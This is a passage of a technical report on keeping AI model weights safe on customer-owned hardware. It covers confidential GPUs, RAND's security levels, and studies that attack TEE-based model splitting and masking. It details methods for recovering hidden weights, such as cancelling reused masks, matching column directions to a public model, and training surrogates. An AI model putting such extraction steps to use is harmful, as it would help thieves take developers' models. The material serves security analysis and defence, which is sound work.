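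Blackwell can in principle replace the bounce buffer with encryption built into the PCIe link, which removes a round of copying, but both chips and the software have to support it. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both generations, and Linux first gained support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026.

### Whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory

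The H100's memory sits inside the same package as the processor. In the post introducing the chip's confidential mode, NVIDIA says this memory is not encrypted but is "considered secure against everyday physical attack tools". The compute engines work on readable weights, and the firewall blocks all other access to them.

Other descriptions are less precise. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory on the B200, but they studied speed and took the security guarantee as given. In a white paper covering both generations, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". That phrase doesn't establish that Blackwell encrypts GPU memory, since it would also apply to the H100, whose memory NVIDIA has plainly said isn't encrypted.

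According to the August 2025 release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a server card with memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts its traffic to that memory. The entry for the B200, whose memory is inside the package, doesn't mention such encryption. Most likely, NVIDIA encrypts memory traffic where it crosses a circuit board and relies on the packaging to protect it elsewhere. A developer should assume that weights in a B200's memory are isolated but not encrypted, unless NVIDIA states otherwise. For the later Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes memory as protected, which could mean encrypted or only isolated. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that data is encrypted in transit on every bus, but this doesn't establish whether it stays encrypted in memory.

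The distinction matters only if an attacker has physical access to the memory. NVIDIA's design is meant to withstand interposers on PCIe and on the main processor's memory. An interposer is a small circuit board inserted into a connection to observe or alter the traffic. To read the H100's on-package memory, an attacker would have to open the chip package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues exclude this attack from the threat model because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A hospital administrator is unlikely to try it, but a state laboratory with several GPUs to spare might.

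### Spreading a model over eight GPUs

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the hospital's 140 GB model needs at least two. The GPUs exchange activations and partial results at every layer over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

On Hopper, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them to one virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's announcement, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, and NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. No other customer shares the GPUs, and the firewall blocks the host's software, but someone who tapped the wiring between GPUs could still read the activations. As with masked offloading, enough matching inputs and outputs of a layer could in principle reveal its weights.

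Blackwell closes this gap with encryption hardware on the NVLink connections. Customers could not use it at first, because the August 2025 release allowed only one B200 per protected virtual machine. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that the 590 driver let eight B200s work together with full NVLink encryption. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for well-configured language models on such a server.

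The B200's extra memory helps as much as the encryption. Eight H100s hold 640 GB, too little for the 810 GB that a 405-billion-weight model needs at 16 bits. Eight B200s, with 183 GB of usable memory each, hold about 1.46 TB. A larger model has to span several servers, which is harder. The August 2025 release notes list direct transfers between a GPU and a network card as incompatible with confidential mode, so data for another server has to pass through the virtual machine, where software has to encrypt it. Rubin addresses this by extending the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

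### What the developer still has to trust

If the whole model is shielded, the developer no longer has to trust the hospital but does have to trust the companies that make the hardware. A split design already relies on the maker of the main processor, Intel or AMD, but treats the GPU and its driver as hostile. Shielding the whole model also requires trusting NVIDIA, which designs the GPU, burns a secret into it, signs its firmware, publishes the reference measurements and runs the revocation service. A thief who obtained NVIDIA's certificate-signing keys could make a fake GPU look genuine.

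The firmware has to be free of serious flaws, and outsiders can check little of it because most of it is closed. The same goes for the main processor. Gu and colleagues cite many published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX. They stress that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the keys and controls the GPU.

The serving software runs alongside the unencrypted weights. Attestation proves which program is running, but the program may still have bugs. If a bug let a specially written prompt run an attacker's code, that code could send the weights out over the network. NVIDIA's zero-trust design explicitly leaves such vulnerabilities to the application's developer, but it reduces the amount of code at risk by using a stripped-down operating system inside the virtual machine.

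The key server must stop accepting firmware versions with known flaws. Otherwise, the hospital can install one and request the key. This is harder to enforce when customers keep their servers off the internet, since NVIDIA warns that a verifier working locally may have outdated information about revoked certificates. The developer can refuse the next request for a key, but can't withdraw one from a machine that is already running.

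The hospital can always switch the machine off. NVIDIA's guarantees don't cover such attacks, which interrupt the developer's service to a customer without exposing the weights.

### Where splitting still has a use

None of this helps on a phone or PC without a confidential GPU, which is the setting Li, Luo and colleagues designed CoreGuard for. Even NVIDIA's recent DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU for AI work, doesn't support confidential computing, according to an answer in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

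A developer whose customers already run supported data-centre GPUs therefore has little reason to split a model. A developer that ships to phones or ordinary PCs has to split the model, fit all of it into the main processor's TEE, or keep it on its own servers.

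## The case for keeping the most valuable weights off other people's machines

Splitting a model and shielding all of it both leave the weights on a machine that someone else controls. A developer can refuse to do that. For frontier models, the case for refusing rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a theft of weights.
2. The device owner has physical access to the machine and as much time as the job takes.
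3. Every additional site adds a chance of failure, and one failure anywhere is enough.
4. On a customer's premises, secure hardware is the only barrier the developer still controls.

If all four hold, no current hardware scheme should be the only barrier between a frontier model and a capable thief. A developer could accept this conclusion and still use confidential GPUs in its own data centres as one barrier among several.

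### How long stolen weights stay valuable

The premise that a leak can't be undone is the easiest to support. RAND cited press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. It counted at least one of the leaks as the permanent loss of a model then at the frontier.

A thief keeps the stolen weights, but they lose value as other models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Once an open model matches the stolen one, the thief has little that other people can't get for free. On that view, the developer loses a lead of a few months.

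Four months may be too low an estimate for the most dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a data insight from October 2026 that puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025. These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, so a stolen, unreleased model could be further ahead.

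A head start gained from stolen weights could also last after those weights are out of date. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier models against the strongest states, focuses mainly on a company close to automating its own AI research. Someone who stole that company's model could use the months of advantage to build a better one.

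How much those months matter depends on what the model can do. The argument for keeping weights on the developer's own machines hardly applies to a private fine-tune for processing insurance claims, where the loss is mostly commercial. Stealing a frontier model also creates a risk of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and that a version of GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A developer that hosts such a model can block harmful requests and suspend accounts, but someone who steals the weights can run the model unmonitored and train away its refusals.

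### The device owner and the number of sites

Model weights lose value each month, so a device's owner has limited time to extract them while they are still worth most. But a few months is a long time to work on a machine in one's own building, and the owner can practise beforehand on identical hardware. Chipmakers exclude many physical attacks from their guarantees, and some model developers acknowledge this. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the company's encrypted deployment option, lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk.

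Most customers would never try this, but the developer also has to consider who else could take control of the site. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the blogger elsiejang1 points out that a state's intelligence services might compel local employees or data-centre operators to cooperate. A hospital that signs a contract in good faith can't promise to resist such pressure.

The risk from additional sites is partly arithmetic. If each site has an independent chance *p* of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* sites loses them is

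1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 18% for 20 sites and 63% for 100. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured failure rate for confidential GPUs that hold frontier weights. The failures also wouldn't be fully independent. A flaw in one chip design would expose every site that uses it, so the hundredth site adds less risk than the formula implies, though it does give one more group of people the opportunity to exploit the flaw.

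Sites also differ in security, and a thief can choose the weakest. Anthropic runs its models on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, but only NVIDIA's appeared to have built-in confidential computing when elsiejang1 surveyed public documentation.

### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

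| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures for weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and access control | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying hard; no access for outside services | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | 4 |
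| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, or purpose-built tamperproof devices | 8 |

The last column is relevant to the premise that secure hardware would be the only layer of defense. RAND calls a layer independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of defeating any given layer would get through two independent layers once in 100 attempts, four once in 10,000 and eight once in 100 million. A developer can build such layers in its own building from guards, locked rooms, restricted cables, monitoring and staff rules. On a customer's premises, the customer controls all of these. If the customer is the attacker, the secure hardware is the only layer left, but RAND asks for two even at SL3.

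RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, although in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. RAND set three conditions for SL4. The TEE must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must be created in the TEE and never leave it, and the TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's answers. RAND noted that the confidential GPUs then available didn't meet the first condition.

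RAND allowed for models on customers' premises even at SL5, but expected them to run in a new kind of hardware security module, a sealed device like those certificate authorities use to guard their most important keys. The module would hold the weights permanently, and its circuits would allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of no such product and said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

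### What has changed since 2024

Confidential GPUs are now ordinary products, and developers have begun to include them in their plans. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference. According to elsiejang1, the design assumes that the attacker fully controls every machine in the system, including those that host the secure enclaves. A developer would have to make the same assumption about a customer's server.

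The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, is much stricter. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights stay in enclaves, which here means isolated computer systems that each occupy a single building, on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if other protections fail. The draft still calls for secure accelerators inside these buildings, but Thiergart and colleagues find that current ones fall short, partly because commercial guarantees exclude physical attacks, so RAND's main reservation from 2024 still stands.

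The module that RAND proposed is also not yet available. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds one point against this case and one for it. Research ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of them away. A rival who learns them could catch up without stealing any weights, which lowers the value of protecting the weights. However, a developer can keep its weights in a few guarded places, unlike most of its other secrets, and it loses that advantage if it ships copies to customers.

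The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, by contrast, promotes exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to models, which could put valuable weights in data centres abroad. Yet when elsiejang1 reviewed the government's technical guidance on hardware security, it didn't cover accelerators, and its material on confidential computing hadn't been updated for almost three years.

### Where developers keep the weights instead

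The usual alternative is to keep the weights in data centres that the developer chooses and let customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then limit how much data leaves. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that caps all output at about 5% of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, the cap would be 50 GB a year, and an intruder would need 20 years to copy all the weights. The cap would also restrict legitimate use. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 50 GB a year is about 400 tokens a second, enough to serve 20 people at a time at 20 tokens a second each. A public service would need many separately capped installations or a much looser cap. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits were practical.

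The sites a developer treats as its own often belong to someone else. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give cloud companies physical control of the hardware that hosts their models. The copies used to answer customers are also more exposed than those in training. Training weights keep changing and stay in a few tightly managed clusters, while finished weights are copied across many machines and stay in memory for long periods. Jain and colleagues say that most of the work of answering customers runs without confidential computing. A strict rule against using other people's machines would therefore prohibit what leading developers already do. A more realistic rule would allow a few large cloud companies, which the developer can inspect and which have a lot of business to lose, but would not allow shipping weights to hundreds of customers.

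Developers' own security is imperfect too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which isn't designed to stop states. It also describes an incident in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. They used the model, but the paper doesn't report that they took its weights. If a state can already steal weights from a developer's headquarters, one well-protected customer site adds little to the total risk. This vulnerability is a reason to improve security at headquarters, and it weakens the argument against customer sites only until the developer does so.

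Some developers do their most sensitive work in their own buildings and use public clouds for the rest. Full physical control suits a model that only the developer's researchers use, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. It suits a worldwide commercial service much less, because the developer would have to build and guard enough data centres to meet all the demand.

Developers can also give customers a weaker model to run locally, such as a distilled model, which is a smaller one trained on a stronger model's answers. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. On Epoch AI's capability index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. The open model is about level with GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. A developer doesn't need secure hardware to protect a model it is willing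 to publish, but this approach doesn't help customers who need the strongest model.

### Customers who can't use a remote model

Some organisations can't send their data to an outside server. Confidential computing can partly solve this by protecting the customer's data instead of the developer's weights. The weights stay with the developer, and the customer sends encrypted data that only the attested model can read. If the hardware's protection fails, the customer's records are exposed but the weights are not. A bank might accept that risk, but the arrangement doesn't help where a law or contract requires data to stay on the premises.

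Other uses need a local model because they can't depend on a network, such as vehicles and medical devices that have to work offline, or military units whose communications an enemy might jam. Many of the machines involved couldn't hold a frontier model, so a smaller model is often the only option regardless of security.

Customers who are refused the best closed models can turn to open ones, which are now good substitutes for many jobs. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The leading open models come from China (Lambert 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*), so an American developer that turns customers away may be sending them to Chinese competitors.

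But if the short lag means a stolen model is worth only a few months' lead, a customer who is refused the weights and runs an open model instead also loses only a few months' progress. For routine work, that customer can manage without the closed model, and the developer loses a sale. Customers need the closed model most when no open model can do what they require. If thieves could misuse that ability, as with finding software flaws, a theft from such a customer's site would also do the most harm.

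## Do results from small vision models carry over to language models?

Much of the case against splitting a model rests on one study of image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues attacked one system from each of the five families described earlier and found that all five leaked nearly as much as a model with no protection. Their networks were tiny by current standards and only sorted small pictures into categories. A language model is much larger, writes text and usually starts from a capable public model. Some of these differences help a thief and others help the developer, so the image results could overstate or understate the risk to language models.

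### The attack on five systems

The researchers tested five standard image networks (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19) on four image datasets. CIFAR10 and STL10 each have 10 classes, such as ships and horses, and CIFAR100 has 100. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, which the networks sorted into four racial categories. In each test, the developer trained all of a public model on private images, then split it using the settings recommended for that system.

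The attacker knows which public model the developer started from, and can send pictures to the protected model and get back a label for each. The number of pictures sent is less than 1% of the number in the training data. For each of the two CIFAR datasets, which have 50,000 training pictures apiece, that means fewer than 500 queries.

1. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the matching places in the public model. Where the TEE hides the private weights, the public ones stay.
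2. The attacker trains this patched model on the labels collected from the queries. The result is the surrogate.
3. The attacker uses the surrogate for membership inference, which means guessing whether a given picture was in the private training data. The surrogate's confidence scores serve as evidence, because the protected model doesn't reveal its own.

The black-box attacker starts from the same public model and has the same number of queries, but can't copy any private weights. Any difference between the two attackers' results therefore comes from the exposed weights. The original evaluations of DarkneTZ and Magnitude used weaker attackers who didn't start from a public model, and so got more reassuring results.

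Attacking ShadowNet took extra work because it disguises the weights it exposes. It adds random masks to a network's filters, the small blocks of weights that each respond to one visual pattern, and then shuffles the filters. But it uses each mask more than once and leaves plain copies of the masks among the disguised filters. The attacker subtracts these filters from one another in pairs. If both contain the same mask, it cancels out, and the attacker can tell because the remaining numbers vary much less than the masks do. The attacker then finds each filter's original position by matching it to the most similar filter in the public model. This worked for more than 95% of filters.

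The table gives the attackers' average accuracy divided by the black-box baseline for three of the networks on all four collections. A perfect defence would score 1.00.

| System | What the TEE held | Surrogate accuracy | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| DarkneTZ | The final classification layer | 3.92 | 1.28 |
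| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear steps | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 |

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues give slightly different figures. The split systems range from 3.76 to 3.92, against 4.24 with no protection. For membership inference, they range from 1.16 to 1.28, against 1.36 with no protection. Those ranges leave out Serdab and ShadowNet, which did worst. ShadowNet's reported average also looks too high, since its 12 individual results average about 3.98. The conclusion is the same with either set of numbers.

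In one case behind these ratios, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR100 classified 81.6% of new pictures correctly, and the black-box attacker's copy classified 15.4% correctly. Attackers facing the five split systems made copies that scored 70.1% to 79.3%. In the membership tests, where guessing would be right half the time, an attacker with the whole model was right 82.8% of the time, and attackers facing the split systems were right 67.6% to 83.7% of the time. Membership inference works well on these networks because they memorise their training data. The ResNet18 in the membership test classified nearly all of its training pictures correctly but only 62% of new ones.

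### No safe setting

Zhang and colleagues tried to remedy this by putting more of the model in the TEE, using the four systems that have an adjustable setting. They increased the shielded part until the surrogate did no better than the black-box baseline. At that point, the TEE was doing on average 82% of the model's arithmetic when they shielded layers starting from the output end, 95% starting from the input end, 91% when they shielded the largest weights, and 95% when they shielded random layers.

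Individual results varied widely around the averages. For AlexNet, shielding from the output end meant running 39% of the arithmetic in the TEE on STL10 and UTKFace, but 100% on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. Across all 12 combinations of network and dataset, this method needed the whole model in the TEE in eight cases, and shielding from the input end needed it in 11. Stopping membership inference required less shielding, but the amount was just as unpredictable. When shielding random layers, the necessary share ranged from 0.1% to 34% for VGG16 and from 11% to 73% for ResNet18.

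A developer therefore can't reuse one model's safe setting on another, and has to attack each new model to find a safe setting for it. That setting may also make the model too slow to be useful. Zhang and colleagues put a TEE at about 30 times slower than a GPU, so a TEE doing 82% of the arithmetic would make the model about 25 times slower.

They attribute the leaks in all five systems to the developer training the model before partitioning it. Training on private data adjusts weights throughout the model, so every layer holds some private information, and any layer the developer exposes will reveal some of it. Their own system, TEESlice, instead has the developer choose the secret part before any private training begins.

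In the 2024 extension of the study, Li and colleagues ran more experiments and got nearly the same result. Surrogates were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 4.57 times without protection. Membership inference was 1.16 to 1.36 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 1.37 times without protection.

The diagnosis also applies to language models, because it doesn't depend on the data being images. If a company fine-tunes all the weights of a language model on private data and then exposes some of them, the exposed weights carry traces of that data. How useful those weights are to a thief depends on how language models differ from these image networks.

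### Text reveals more than labels

A label chosen from 100 classes carries at most 6.6 bits of information, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to 16.6 bits and a 500-token answer up to 8,300. A real answer carries less because much of its text is predictable, but still far more than a label. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which gives the attacker even more information.

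This helps the attacker against every kind of defence, including whole-model shielding. It also makes a split design look better than it is, because the black-box baseline rises and the design can match it more easily while protecting less of the model's value. Probabilities would also make membership inference simpler, since the attacker would no longer need a surrogate to supply confidence scores.

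All of this is inference, because neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how much a thief gains when a model returns pages of text. Zhou's group tested language models only as classifiers, which return labels as the image networks do. The attack by Liu's group doesn't query the protected model at all.

### Strong public models raise the baseline

Public image models were already common. Huang and colleagues attacked Android apps by looking for public models that resembled the ones inside the apps. The attack fooled 38 of the 53 apps whose developers had adapted an existing model. Public language models are now more capable and can do many tasks with little or no extra training.

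A good public model helps the attacker make a better copy, but it also helps the black-box attacker. Zhou and colleagues measured this on MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both attackers had 1% of the task data.

| Public starting model | Weights | Black-box attacker | Attacker with all the private weights |
|---|---|---|---|
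| BERT-Base | 110 million | 45.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 490 million | 66.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 72.4% | 91.4% |

The exposed weights gave the attacker an advantage of 39 percentage points with BERT and about 19 with the larger Qwen model. Each figure comes from a single run, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On SST-2, a test of whether a review is positive or negative, the black-box attacker did worse with the smaller Qwen model (51%) than with BERT (58%).

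If public models keep improving, a black-box attacker may eventually come close to the private model on simple tasks. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the copy is within five points of the original. Once a black-box attacker can get that close, no method of shielding the weights would pass their test.

Across all their tests, which include one image model, an attacker with every private weight was only 1.46 times as accurate as the black-box attacker, compared with about 4.3 times in the image study. But this ratio depends on how many possible answers a task has, so the lower figure doesn't show that attackers gain less from a language model's weights. On a task with two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so the ratio can hardly exceed 2. In the image study, the ratio with no protection was about 2 on UTKFace, which has four classes, and between 5.3 and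 6.7 on CIFAR100, which has 100. When Zhang and colleagues tried a language model, BART, on three sentence-classification tasks, the ratio fell to 1.45.

A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the two attackers that the exposed material closes. For DarkneTZ in the ResNet18 example above, it closed 83%. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, attackers facing six disguises built from existing techniques closed 96% or more on average. Against a new disguise that Zhou and colleagues propose, the same attack did no better on average than the black-box baseline, but they didn't adapt the attack to it. For the existing designs, the image results carry over to small language models used as classifiers.

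### Phones can hold less of the model

The settings in the image study would require a lot of memory in a language model. For a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, SOTER's 20% of the layers would take about 3 GB. Magnitude's 1% of the weights would take 160 MB, plus space to record their positions. Both exceed the largest TrustZone allotment listed earlier, as does a single feed-forward matrix.

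This helps the attacker, because the developer can hide less, though the evidence is arithmetic rather than an experiment. Most systems for language models instead use masked offloading, as ShadowNet does, so ShadowNet is the most relevant of the five image systems. It also gave the least protection. Later masking schemes may not fail the same way, because the attack exploited a particular way that ShadowNet reused its masks. Still, the result shows that masking can look thorough and hide almost nothing from someone with the public model.

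The memory limit isn't fixed either. Huang and colleagues describe newer phone systems, such as TZ-LLM, that enlarge the secure memory when a model needs more and run the entire language model inside it. If phone makers adopt them, this difference would matter much less.

### Layers of the same shape

An image network's layers usually differ in shape, while a transformer repeats nearly the same block dozens of times. An attacker who can recover one matrix can therefore use the same program on the rest. Liu and colleagues did this on 48 to 128 matrices per model, without tuning the attack for each one, and put at least 99.9% of the shuffled columns back in the right order.

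Repetition may also make a hidden layer easier to replace. All layers have inputs and outputs of the same length, so an attacker could fill a gap with a copy of the neighbouring layer and retrain it. Each block also adds its result to its input, so the signal still gets through if a block is missing. ResNets do this too, and splitting didn't protect them. But SLIP tested language models with layers skipped and found that they worked poorly without the early ones, so an attacker couldn't count on every layer being easy to replace.

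The developer could also benefit from repetition. If models in the same family respond to shielding in the same way, a setting that is safe for one might be safe for the others, which was never true of the image networks. This is speculation, because Zhou et al. and Liu et al. studied disguised weights and didn't look for the share of a transformer that a TEE would have to hold.

### Fine-tuned weights stay close to the public ones

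Fine-tuning can greatly change what a model does while changing its weights very little. The columns of the private weights therefore still resemble those of the public model, and an attacker can match the columns to undo a shuffle.

Researchers have measured this advantage for both kinds of model. In the image study, it let attackers match over 95% of ShadowNet's filters. Liu and colleagues matched every column in BERT and GPT-2, which were disguised by a newer method. The attacks and defences differ, so the higher figure doesn't prove that language models are easier to match, but it gives no sign that they are harder.

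Heavier training might make matching harder. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 with very small adjustments at each step and matched 100% of the columns. They trained one of their image transformers with adjustments that started 50 to 100 times larger and matched 99.95%. The models and tasks also differed, so this is at most a hint. A company that spends months training a public model on new data could change the weights much more than these tests did. Liu and colleagues' method relies on the changes being small compared with the weights, so it would stop working once the changes grew too large.

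The same closeness could help a developer who keeps the private changes separate from the start, because small changes might fit in a TEE.

### General ability takes more queries to copy

To copy a classifier, an attacker needs enough examples to learn one task. For SST-2, 1% of the data is about 670 examples, and for MNLI it is about 3,900. A general language model can write code, translate and answer questions about law, and a few thousand queries would not cover all of that.

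This helps the developer against a thief who has only the model's answers. It also makes it impractical to set the attacker's budget as a share of the training data, which is the usual method. One per cent of a 10-trillion-token training set would be 100 billion tokens, which a device writing 20 tokens a second would need 158 years to produce. A real thief could run many requests at once and would need much less data, since the aim is to copy useful skills rather than repeat the training. These studies don't measure how much less. For a general model, it would make more sense to set the budget as a number of queries or an amount of computing power.

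A model's weights are more valuable to a thief when querying the model is a poor way to copy it. In the CoreGuard tests on school mathematics, an attacker with all the weights did far better than a black-box attacker, who could only query the model. The gap is exaggerated because the black-box attacker didn't have the public starting model. Still, a leak that saves a thief a few hundred queries when copying an image classifier could save months of work when copying a general model. A split design therefore has more to protect in a general model than in an image classifier, even though it is easier to keep a black-box attacker's results poor.

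### The largest models tested

Several groups have now attacked or defended language models, although most of those models were small, as the table shows. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write, in their July 2026 survey of AI on mobile devices, that security research still concentrates on images and that other areas remain unexplored.

| Study | Largest language model | Weights | What the researchers tested |
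|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 | About 124 million | Recovery of disguised weights, then sentiment classification |
| Zhang and colleagues | BART | Under 1 billion | Sentence classification, with their own defence only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | Sentence classification against several disguises |
| SLIP's designers | LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | Damage from removing the secret part; attempts to retrain it used the smaller Phi-2 |
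| CoreGuard's designers | LLaMA3-8B | 8 billion | Several tasks, including school mathematics |
| Saini and colleagues | LLaMA-3 8B, scaled to 405B | 8 billion to 405 billion | Recovery of secrets from reused masks |

The attack by Saini and colleagues is the only one in the table that reaches the size of the largest open models. It exploits the arithmetic of the masks rather than training a surrogate, so it doesn't show how good a surrogate of a very large model would be. In the tests at 7 and 8 billion weights, designers evaluated their own systems, and they had less reason than an outsider to look for the best attack.

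Size alone probably won't protect a disguised model. Liu and colleagues ran their complete attack on BERT in 11.5 seconds, and the work for each matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width. An 8-billion-weight Llama has about three times as many matrices, and they are about five times as wide, so the attack would take an estimated one to two hours on similar hardware. Their theory also predicts that the mask becomes easier to find as matrices get wider, but this depends on conditions that they checked only on small models. Both the time estimate and the prediction are extrapolations.

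The main finding of the image study holds for existing designs in language models of up to 1.5 billion weights that are fine-tuned as classifiers. Someone with the public model can use the exposed weights to get most of what the developer wanted to protect, even when the weights are disguised in any of the six existing ways that Zhou and colleagues attacked. Only their own new disguise held up, but the attack they used wasn't designed for it. The fourfold ratio doesn't carry over, because it depends on the number of classes and the quality of the public model.

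Much less is known about the models that developers would most want to protect. The independent attacks in the table don't test whether a stolen copy can hold a conversation, write working software or carry out a long task, and they don't include a model that its developer trained heavily after taking the public version. Zhang and colleagues left membership inference out of their BART tests because they expected no extra leakage from their own design, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report it. So a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on patient records would have only the image results to judge whether a split model exposes who those patients are.

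## Can cheap masking hide weights from someone who watches the accelerator?

In a masked scheme, the device owner can read every matrix the accelerator holds and every number that enters or leaves it. Adding a full matrix R of random numbers to a weight matrix W would hide W well, but the TEE would have to multiply the activations X by R to remove the mask's effect from the result, which takes as much work as multiplying X by W. Zhou and colleagues call this construction "self-defeating".

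Storing R is easy because a short secret key can generate billions of random-looking numbers on demand, but multiplying by R takes a lot of computation. A TEE can do it efficiently only if R has some pattern, such as being mostly zeros or having columns that are all combinations of the same few vectors. Every practical scheme therefore uses a mask with a pattern. The scheme's security depends on whether the pattern that lets the TEE remove the mask with little computation also lets the device owner remove it.

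### What each kind of mask leaves visible

Zhou and colleagues found that the published schemes they examined disguise weights with just four operations, alone or in combination.

| Operation | Schemes that use it | How the TEE undoes it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the columns | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak | Puts the results back in order | Every column, in a different place |
| Multiply columns by secret numbers | SOTER, TSQP, ArrowCloak | Divides the results | The direction of every column |
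| Add a sparse mask, which is mostly zeros | NNSplitter, Magnitude | Subtracts a small product | Nearly all of the entries |
| Add a low-rank mask, whose columns combine a few shared vectors | LoRO, ArrowCloak | Subtracts two thin products | The part of each column that lies outside the shared directions |

A column's direction depends only on the ratios between its entries. In the worked example, the secret column (1, 3) reached the accelerator as (3, 9), which is three times as long but points the same way. If the public starting model has the column (1, 3.1) in that position, an observer can match the two because they point in nearly the same direction. In a real model, unrelated columns hardly ever point in similar directions by chance, though they might if they had only two entries. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right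 angles. For two unrelated random columns with 768 entries, the width of BERT, it is typically within a few hundredths of zero.

A sparse mask protects the weights even less. Magnitude changes about 1% of the entries and leaves the rest readable, so most columns keep roughly the same direction.

A low-rank mask changes every entry, but it shifts the columns along only a few directions. If each column has 4,096 entries, a rank-16 mask leaves 4,080 directions unmasked. Raising the rank covers more of them but gives the TEE more work. For a square matrix with n columns, removing a rank-r mask takes about 2rn multiplications per token, compared with n² for the full product. The saving therefore disappears at r = n/2, when the mask still covers only half of the directions. Making the model larger doesn't help, because the break-even rank is always half the width.

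### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Wang, Dong and colleagues presented ArrowMatch, an attack based on column directions, in *Game of Arrows* (2025). ArrowMatch compares the disguised columns with those of the public model and uses the similarities to undo the shuffle. It then adjusts the columns' lengths using answers collected from the protected model. According to Liu and colleagues, it exposed weaknesses in five widely used lightweight defences.

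The same paper proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. For each secret column wᵢ, the accelerator receives

w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ is a secret positive number, qᵢ is a secret multiplier and v is one secret vector that all the columns share. The TEE makes v by adding up the secret columns in random proportions:

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ.

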